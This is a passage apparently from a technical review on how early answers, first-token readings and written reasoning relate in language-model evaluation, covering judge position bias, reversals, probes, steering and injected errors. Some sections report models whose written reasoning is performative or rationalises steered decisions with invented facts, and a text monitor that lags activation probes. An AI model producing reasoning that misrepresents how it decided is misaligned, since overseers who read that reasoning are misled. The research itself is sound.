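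A developer who knows earlier test results could still commit in advance to a flattering measure, so the choice needs a reason that outsiders can check against how people use the product. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a study of safety filters, gives such a reason. Its main safety measure is how often users see harmful content, and it rejects a conditional rate of harmful responses because blocking more traffic would automatically improve that rate.

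Cost is a weaker objection to taking several readings when they come from the same responses. An evaluator can read the opening from the finished text and, if the provider supplies them, record the first token's probabilities during the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira computed several measures for each of about 17,500 planned runs and paid about $120 in model fees. Uses that need different prompts require separate runs, and judge models or human graders add to the cost. An evaluator can limit these costs by applying the secondary readings only to a random sample.

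The objection that a law or company policy needs one number and one limit is harder to answer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* accepts that a combined score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But a combined score could hide an agent's forbidden tool calls behind thousands of polite refusals in chat. A rule can avoid this, and determine which reading applies, by naming the use along with the limit, for example "no more than 1% of test requests may lead to a forbidden tool call".

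Choosing the reading to fit the use works for a product with a few known uses. The developer of an open-weight model can't list everything other people will build with it, and a model can pass in every listed use and fail in an untested one. A rule could require the model to pass in several common uses, but regulators would have to revise the list as those uses changed.

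## How often the two readings disagree, and why

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found mismatch rates as high as 66% between the first token and the finished answer, but that figure combined replies that never opened with an answer and those that opened with one answer and ended with another. Newer studies count these separately. In small judge models, most of the disagreement came from replies with no opening verdict, and only a few percent of opening verdicts were later reversed. Changing whether the prompt asks for the answer or the reasoning first can change more answers than that, but this comparison is between separate replies to different prompts.

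### Judges that do not open with a verdict

Villuri and colleagues measured both non-commitment and reversals in five judge models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each judge compared two responses to the same instruction and was prompted to answer with exactly one character. They used 620 pairs from JudgeBench, which contains technical questions, and 419 from LLMBar, which contains short instruction-following tasks. They turned off Qwen3's thinking mode.

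Each judge compared every pair of responses twice, once in each order. If it chose the same position both times, its preference had flipped from one response to the other. The share of pairs with a flip is a standard measure of position bias.

The researchers took a first-token score, then let the judge write up to 500 tokens and parsed its verdict from the text. If they found no verdict, they tried again with 1,500 tokens. They counted a judge as committed on a pair only if its most probable first token was a permitted label in both orders.

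| Judge | Test | Labels | Commitment rate | Flips, first token | Flips, mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
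| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

The mixed reading uses the first token where the judge committed and the written verdict elsewhere, so the two flip rates must match when commitment is 100%. With the labels X and Y, the three Qwen3 judges failed to commit on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, and this share did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

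Across the Qwen3 judges and label sets, the forced read flipped on 89.7% of the 924 pairs without commitment and the written verdict on 47.5%, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval 37 to 47). On 405 pairs only the forced read flipped, and on 15 only the written verdict did. In each of those 420 pairs, the two readings must have disagreed in exactly one of the two orders, so they gave different verdicts in at least 420 of the 1,848 judgements (23%).

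This result comes from one model family, because Llama and Phi had only 19 uncommitted pairs between them. The researchers also excluded 88 judgements in which they found no verdict after 1,500 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B in particular often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

### Why the forced read picks the first response

A judge that is about to start an explanation hasn't written any comparison yet, so the forced read depends only on which label is slightly more probable as the next token. If that preference doesn't depend on the responses' content, swapping the responses leaves the chosen label the same. That label now refers to the other response, so the result counts as a flip.

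In 827 of the 829 flips, the forced read chose the first response both times. Villuri and colleagues did not test why. A plausible explanation is that a judge about to explain itself would usually discuss the first response first, so its answer is more likely to open with that response's label. The labels stayed in place when the responses swapped, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the label X. But the pattern also held for A/B and 1/2, so it isn't specific to the letter X.

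The forced read changed measured bias far more than accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a judge cannot tell which response in any pair is better. If the forced read always picks the response shown first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50% and its flip rate is 100%. A judge that picked a response at random but kept the same choice in both orders would also be about 50% accurate, with a flip rate of zero.

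The Qwen3 judges were in a similar position, since both readings were close to chance on the uncommitted pairs. In seven of ten combinations of judge, test and labels, the choice of reading changed accuracy by less than one point, and the largest change was 6.7 points. The flip rate changed by up to 22 points. Someone grading answers with these judges might never notice the problem, but it would lead an auditor to overstate their position bias. Accuracy would probably suffer more with a judge that could work out the right answer by reasoning, because always picking the first response would still score only 50%.

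### What makes a model open with something else

Commitment depends heavily on the prompt and the task, so an evaluator can't take a commitment rate from someone else's study. Cappelletti and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B opened with an option on 9.5% of MMLU questions, while in the judge study it did so on 99.8% of pairs. The one-character instruction probably explains part of the gap, but the two studies also used different tasks, so their results don't show how much.

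Small changes within one study also affect the commitment rate. Replacing the labels X and Y with 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's rate on JudgeBench by 17 points. Its rate also rose from 50.6% on JudgeBench to 100% on LLMBar. Villuri and colleagues suggest that this is because JudgeBench's technical questions lead the model to work step by step.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, provide further evidence that the kind of question matters. They measured how often models with thinking turned off replied with only an answer. Models open with an answer at least this often, since other replies may also begin with one. The researchers also rewrote the same numerical questions in three forms. Qwen3-32B gave only an answer to 10.5% of the questions with lettered options, 62.5% of those asking whether a proposed answer was correct, and none of those asking for the number itself.

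The subject of a question matters even when the format stays the same. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B answered with just a letter on 95.5% of humanities questions but 36.4% of STEM questions. It was more accurate on the STEM questions (91.3% against 71.6%), so the longer responses were not a sign that it lacked the answer. Models may have learned to write out their working where a calculation would help.

An instruction can stop a model from writing out its reasoning, but this sometimes makes its answers much less accurate. When the prompt asked for the final answer without any reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave only an answer at least 99.8% of the time on each of the six tests. Its accuracy hardly changed on yes-or-no questions, but fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 28.5 points on the harder problems in MATH. An evaluator who raises the commitment rate this way may be measuring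 answers much less accurate than those the model would ordinarily give.

### Reversals within one reply

When a judge opens with a verdict, its final verdict is usually the same. Villuri and colleagues checked 300 committed pairs for each of four judges and compared the first token with the final verdict wherever they could parse one.

| Judge | Reversals | Verdicts parsed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
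| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 271 | 5.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14 | 257 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 285 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 300 | 0% |

The reversal rate depends partly on how often a judge keeps writing after the first letter, because a reply that stops there can't reverse. Four judges are too few to show whether the reversal rate is also related to the commitment rate.

The overall mismatch rate combines both sources of disagreement:

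mismatch rate = (share not committed × mismatch rate there) + (share committed × reversal rate)

For Qwen3-8B at its lowest commitment rate, 50.6%, we can make a rough estimate by applying the pooled minimum disagreement rate of 23% to uncommitted pairs. Non-commitment then contributes at least 0.494 × 23%, or about 11 percentage points of disagreement, and reversals contribute 0.506 × 2.8%, or about 1.4 points. Checking whether that judge commits would catch most of the disagreement. Villuri and colleagues propose generating text only where the judge doesn't commit, which removed 85.5% of the generation in their tests but left the reversals undetected.

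Reversals can be much more common when an evaluator forces a model to answer before it has done any work. Lei and colleagues started each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, the notation that mathematics tests use to mark a final answer. They gave the same 5,687 questions to four models, with temperature set to zero and thinking turned off, and collected 22,748 replies. They checked whether the model wrote another box later in the reply and whether its contents differed from the first.

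| Model or question type | Stopped after the answer | A later box differed | Share of continued replies with a different box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.9% | 17.9% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 1.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.3% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.1% | 4.9% | 52.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.5% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Multiple choice | 68.3% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 60.4% | 16.6% | 48.9% |
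| All | 69.4% | 6.3% | 28.1% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, excludes replies that stopped after the answer and those whose first box was unusable. A later box differed from the first in 6.3% of all replies, but in 28.1% of those that gave a usable answer and continued. On open-ended mathematics, the second figure was nearly half.

In one reply, Qwen3-235B answered yes when asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress. It then compared the crab's leg span with the mattress and ended with "Correction: The answer is no."

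These counts only approximate the number of reversals. The comparison was literal, so "0.5" and "1/2" would count as different answers. A reply was counted if any later box differed from the first, even if the last box returned to the first answer. The comparison also missed corrections written without a box. Almost a third of DeepSeek's replies had an unusable first box, often because the model left the box empty or never closed it.

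A low reversal rate also doesn't mean that the model would have reached the same answer by writing freely. On open-ended questions, the answer in the first box was right 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 83.8% for the same four models' ordinary replies with thinking off. The two sets of runs used different samples and some different settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. Qwen3-235B stopped after its forced answer on 94.5% of these questions, although only 40.7% of its answers were right. Reading its replies to the end would reveal hardly any reversals, because it usually wrote nothing after the forced answer, even when that answer was wrong.

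### Asking for the answer first or the reasoning first

Some researchers have compared two complete replies, one to a prompt that asks for the answer before the explanation and one to a prompt that asks for the explanation first. A difference between the two answers shows how much the answer depends on the text before it. It is not a reversal, since each reply may be internally consistent.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing as an American with a given party and housing situation. They ran 90 matched prompts in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a brief explanation, and explanation followed by choice. Each prompt had four main questions, which gave 360 comparisons per model. The table shows how often the choice in each format with an explanation matched the choice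 in the choice-only format.

| Model | Choice first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The models sampled at temperature 0.7, so some answers would have changed between runs anyway. The choice-first column roughly shows how many, because there the model still chose before explaining. Explaining first lowered agreement by a further 17 points for Qwen, 9 for Phi and 34 for Gemma. In Phi's case, 15.3% of choices became less supportive of the housing and 14.4% became more supportive, so its average score barely moved and comparing only averages would have missed nearly all of these changes.

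Whether explaining first makes answers more accurate depends on the model and the task. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models that take images as input. One task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On the contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5 scored higher when it answered first (75.6) than when it explained first (62.4). Explaining first and answering first gave the same label on only 58.1% of these items for Qwen and 63.5% for LLaVA.

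Whether a model explains or answers first can also change which position it favours. In another task, Qwen2.5-VL chose which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was correct, its accuracy was 71.5% if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 63.5% and 62.5%, but answering first moved the model towards the second image. As with the Qwen3 judges, average accuracy did not reveal the large change in position bias, although the judges' forced read favoured the first position.

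Some of the disagreement came from parsing, because Qwen2.5-VL's explanation-first replies more often broke the required format or rejected every option. Training on both orders removed most of the format errors and raised agreement on the contradictions to over 92% for both models.

Answering first clearly helped in Hoque and Hossain (2026), *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. The models had to pick the only true statement from three plausible ones about an image. Answering first lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate from 9.2% to 5.0%, and the 3B model's from 14.2% to 8.2%. For the 7B model, the change of order altered 39 of 500 answers, correcting 29 and making 8 correct ones wrong. The other two changed from one wrong statement to another.

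Hoque and Hossain based their prompt on the idea that a fluent explanation can draw the model towards a plausible but false statement. The result fits that idea but doesn't test it directly. Truncated replies are not the main cause, at least in a second model family they tried, where excluding the 3.2% of reason-first replies that ended before giving an answer lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%.

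Judging shows a similar split between tasks. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small models as judges, which marked answers as correct or incorrect either within 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192. Quick verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, while reasoning was more accurate on general tasks for 8. The judges were given the reference answer, so marking mathematics often meant checking whether two results matched. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%, so at least 23% of its verdicts must have changed. The quick prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in more than length.

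### What is known about leading closed models

None of these studies measured how often a leading closed model's forced read differs from its finished answer. Villuri and colleagues tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters because leading commercial judges don't expose the necessary scores. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of the forced-answer experiment because they could not confirm that either service would continue a reply started by the evaluator. Partial measurements were possible on some older models. For GPT-4o, *MORABLES* used the 20 most probable tokens that OpenAI returned, and these consistently included the answer labels.

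Lei and colleagues searched ordinary written replies for cases where the model opened with a boxed answer and then kept writing. They found none in 28,417 boxed replies from GPT-5.4 and one in 24,637 from Gemini 3 Flash, so reversals of an opening boxed answer must have been at least as rare. However, the search would miss a reply that opened with a plain "Yes" and boxed "no" at the end, and the prompts encouraged models to box only their final answer.

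*Beyond Correctness* counted unresolved contradictions in replies to 2,415 difficult questions about images. A judge model found them in 1.18% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies with thinking off and 0.44% with it on. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 0.75% and 0.14%. The researchers chose questions likely to cause failures, so ordinary use might produce fewer contradictions. The judge's labels were also unreliable, since only 53.7% of the contradictions it reported in a separate set of human-labeled replies were real.

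These rates also don't measure how often replies reverse their first answer, which would require counting both open corrections and unacknowledged changes of answer. In this scheme, a contradiction can be between any two claims in a reply, and an open correction of the first answer counts as leaked reasoning, a category that includes much else.

Prompts that push for a conclusion first may produce more conflicts in closed models. In Jo's car-wash test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 of the 20 replies for one user profile recognised that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 passed the check for recommending driving. The sample is tiny and the scoring used pattern matching, so the results only justify testing such prompts on a larger scale.

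### Counting reversals from the text

An evaluator can count reversals in any model's visible replies without access to its probabilities. One grader reads only the opening sentence and records its verdict, or "none". A second grader reads only the rest of the reply and records its conclusion, or "none", so the opening can't influence how the second grader reads the conclusion.

Among replies that open with a verdict and go on to reach a conclusion, the reversal rate is the share in which the two differ. The evaluator should separately report replies that have no opening verdict and those that stop after the answer. Otherwise a model could appear to have few reversals only because it rarely answers first or rarely explains.

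Extraction errors can easily outnumber real reversals. If each grader is wrong 2% of the time on a two-option question, and their errors are independent, about 4% of consistent replies will look like reversals. People need to check every apparent reversal, plus a sample of the other replies to find reversals the graders missed. They can also record whether the reply contains an explicit correction, as in the crab example, or gives both answers without one.

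Estimating a low reversal rate takes a large sample. None of the 300 Llama-3.1-8B replies contained a reversal, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 replies that open with a verdict and then continue. If only one reply in ten does this, the evaluator has to collect about 15,000 replies.

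If the provider allows greedy decoding, the evaluator can also measure the commitment rate from text, because the first token the model writes is its most probable one. If the model reasons privately before replying, the visible opening already reflects that reasoning. The evaluator should then report results with reasoning on and off separately, because with it off the model gives its opening verdict before any reasoning.

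## Whether the early answer fixes the finished one

If a model has settled its answer before it starts to reason, an evaluator could read that answer early and ignore the rest of the reply. Researchers have tested this by looking for the answer in the model's internal activations, by interrupting its reasoning to ask for an answer, and by altering the activations or the text to see whether the answer changes. An early signal may predict the finished answer without causing it. The evidence that early signals predict the finished answer is strong for easy questions and weaker for hard ones. Some evidence suggests that they also help cause it, but later text can often overturn an early answer.

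### Predicting an answer before the reasoning

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso used probes to predict the final answers of five small models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

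The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used only the activations at that last colon, before the model had written anything. The researchers averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = mean activation before "yes" answers − mean activation before "no" answers

The probe assigns a higher probability to "yes" the more closely a new question's activations point in the direction *w*. The researchers randomised which answer was option A, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

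They also tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer, and let the model answer again. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, no reasoning | Answers changed, false reasoning |
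|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65.4% to 89.6%, which suggests that the model often worked out the answer as it wrote. On anachronisms the probes were almost perfect, yet false reasoning overturned more than half of every model's correct answers, so even a highly predictable answer can be easy to change.

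Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the model has chosen an answer. In one test sentence, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If the activations represent the scene as impossible, a probe can predict the answer from that alone. Cox and colleagues favour this interpretation because the directions they found tended to correspond to general ideas such as "impossible" rather than to the answer labels.

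*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested probes that read activations partway through the reasoning, just before the model mentions a possible answer. In some tests, the probe could have been detecting the answer the model was about to mention, whether or not the model would finish with it. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was the stronger signal, but the paper argues that even this is not evidence of when the model committed to that answer.

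A model may have an early answer even when a probe detects it only weakly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B never changed their logical deduction answers when the researchers removed the reasoning, although their probes reached an AUC of only about 0.7. This test may understate how much the reasoning matters, since it covered only correct replies and kept worked examples of reasoning in the prompt.

### Easy recall and hard questions

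The same contrast between tasks appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to reason at length before answering. They used a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA.

They used three methods to predict each model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. The first was a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far, because probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and scored the answer letters, as Lanham and colleagues did in their 2023 tests. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labeled the reasoning so far with the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it did not yet indicate one.

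On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on the hard questions.

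Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps deliberating in writing even though its activations already indicate a confident answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, a probe of its activations gave option B more than 90% confidence from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

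Another example shows that a confident early answer can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the model's text distinguished the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. An evaluator who had stopped at 90% confidence would have recorded a different answer from the one the model finally gave.

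Backtracking of this kind was about twice as common per step in MMLU replies where the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point. Those replies had 0.045 reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step, against 0.020 in the 215 of 522 replies where confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The difference suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty. But they did not reliably occur within a few steps of a shift in the probe's confidence, so an evaluator can't use a "wait" in the text to tell when the answer changed.

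Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When the researchers ran smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU questions, the final answer was harder to predict at the start. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of its reasoning.

### Demanding an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answering to trace how an answer develops, taking one answer before the reasoning began and another after each sentence of it. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

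That average combines tasks with very different results. The table shows the share of replies in which the forced answer never changed, before any smoothing to remove brief changes.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several tools | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
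| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

An evaluator could almost always predict Qwen3's final choice of tool from its choice before any reasoning. In mathematics, the forced answer changed at least once in most replies, though in some it may have returned to the first one.

On harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change of answer. This supports the claim that models write more than they need, but not the claim that they decide before they reason, because the earlier part of the reasoning may have produced the answer.

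*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, probed one model's decision at four points in its reasoning and found that the decision formed late. Cutting the reasoning in half removed the part where the model usually decided.

Forcing an answer early in a model's reasoning may also create that answer, as an answer stem at the start of a reply can. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted the same unfinished reasoning with two differently worded requests for an answer. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. A model that had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should usually give it under either wording. Across all positions, the two wordings produced correct answers almost equally often, so one bad prompt doesn't explain the early disagreement.

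The final answer is also hard to recognise when it first appears. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens, then found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. The reasoning after that point made up 54% of the total on a set of hard problems and 64% on a broader set. But stopping the model once three consecutive forced answers agreed lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 percentage points, because some of those answers would still have changed.

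Lorup then trained the model on its own shortest correct replies. The new model, Concise-9B, used 66% as many tokens as the original and was about as accurate when both had a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens. Of the reasoning it cut, 86% came after the answer had settled. But when Lorup let unfinished replies run to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original, mostly in competition mathematics. The model could skip most late reasoning without losing accuracy, but some of it was useful on the longest problems.

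### Changing the answer from inside

To test whether an early signal causes the answer, researchers can alter it and see what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of a direction such as *w* to the model's activations while it writes:

new activation = old activation + α × *w*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". A large change to the activations can damage a model's reasoning whatever the direction of the change, so Cox and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same size, at right angles to *w*. Steering along *w* changed more answers than steering along the random vectors did, especially in the two largest models.

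The steered models wrote reasoning to go with their new answers. One called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player and used this to support the answer it had been steered towards. In other cases, the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow from them. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

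GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 wrong answers. In 47 cases the premises were false but supported the conclusion, in 40 they were true but did not support it, and in 108 they were false and did not support it. It classified the other five as sound, but these must include misclassifications, because sound reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer. Since more than half the sample had both faults and some of the reasoning was incoherent, damage to the model's reasoning may explain part of the effect.

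The experiment also doesn't show that the steering worked by changing an early decision. The researchers applied it at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly without changing any belief the model had at the start.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, similarly tested whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two reasoning models, would call a tool on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. Some of this accuracy may reflect the prompt more than any decision, because many requests came with no suitable tool. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning matched more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed a substantial minority of decisions.

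The researchers then steered 100 decisions in each direction for each model and test. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the strongest steering setting, with reasoning on.

| Model and test | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

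Directions taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calling.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model said it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default settings or intentions to justify the call.

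These explanations are rationalisations, but the reasoning may still have helped to change the decision. The same steering changed 49% and 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call with reasoning turned on, but only 18% and 29% with it turned off. The steered activations may have produced biased text, which then pushed the model further. Alternatively, the longer replies may have given the steering more tokens to act on.

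Steering has failed in some models. Cox and colleagues could barely change the answers of the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But the failure could come from the steering method. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its design, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network, needs another technique.

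### Recovering from errors in the text

Researchers have put errors into models' reasoning text to test how much the finished answer depends on that text and how much on the early answer. An error would always carry through to the finished answer if the text alone determined it, and would have no effect if the early answer were impossible to overturn.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model put a mistake into that text, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

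| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The small models usually failed to recover, while DeepSeek-R1 lost little accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special reasoning training, sometimes corrected itself in its written answer. For example, it used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, but its output then gave the correct rate from the problem, 1.2, and recalculated.

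Recovery also depended on whether the model had written the text it was continuing. QwQ, a reasoning model, scored 66.4% on GSM8K after an error in its own solution but 24.0% after one in another model's. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ often failed to start its usual self-checking when the text was in an unfamiliar style.

Knowing where an error is may not be enough to fix it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models similar to Llama had success rates below 40% even when they were told where the error was. Reasoning models can do better. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often reached the right final answer after an inserted error had corrupted their reasoning.

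Recovering from a mistake in the working differs somewhat from retracting a stated answer. After a mistaken step, the model still has to reach an answer, but once it has stated one it can stop, as Qwen3-235B usually did in the tests by Lei and colleagues.

### Why difficulty matters

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how the effect of an inserted error varies with the task. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model reached a wrong answer. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

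| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The errors in GSM8K were changes to numbers or operations, while those in the other two tests were mostly false statements, so the kind of error might explain part of the difference. But the difficulty of the task mattered far more. When Jia and Mu put numerical errors into BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, Gemma reached a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as with the numerical errors in GSM8K. False statements in GSM8K solutions led it to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time.

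The BBH figure in the table is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's replies and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three tests did not change.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, followed far fewer errors than the other two models. Its pattern across tests also differed from theirs, perhaps because the researchers kept only its longer replies.

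These results conflict with the previous experiment in one respect. Gemma 2 9B almost always recovered from an error on GSM8K, but the larger Gemma 2 27B was right only 12.1% of the time after one. Jia and Mu tested only questions that the model could already answer, but this explains little of the gap, because the 27B model solved 90.8% of the problems without an inserted error. They also put some errors late in the solution, where errors did less damage in their tests. Neither study shows whether the position of the error or the kind of mistake explains the rest of the gap. A recovery rate evidently depends on how the researchers insert the error, so an evaluator should not treat it as a fixed property of the model.

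A model that reaches the right answer despite an error in its reasoning may not have settled on that answer in advance. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can work out the correct value again. Early commitment and quick recalculation give the same result on easy problems. If a model follows a false step to a wrong answer on a hard problem, however, it had not committed to an answer firmly enough to keep it despite the error. The 2023 tests that cut reasoning short showed a similar link with difficulty.

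These findings mean that evaluators can rely on an early reading most safely when the model can answer from memory or choose between a few obvious actions, and least safely when it has to calculate.

### Models that can revise their opening

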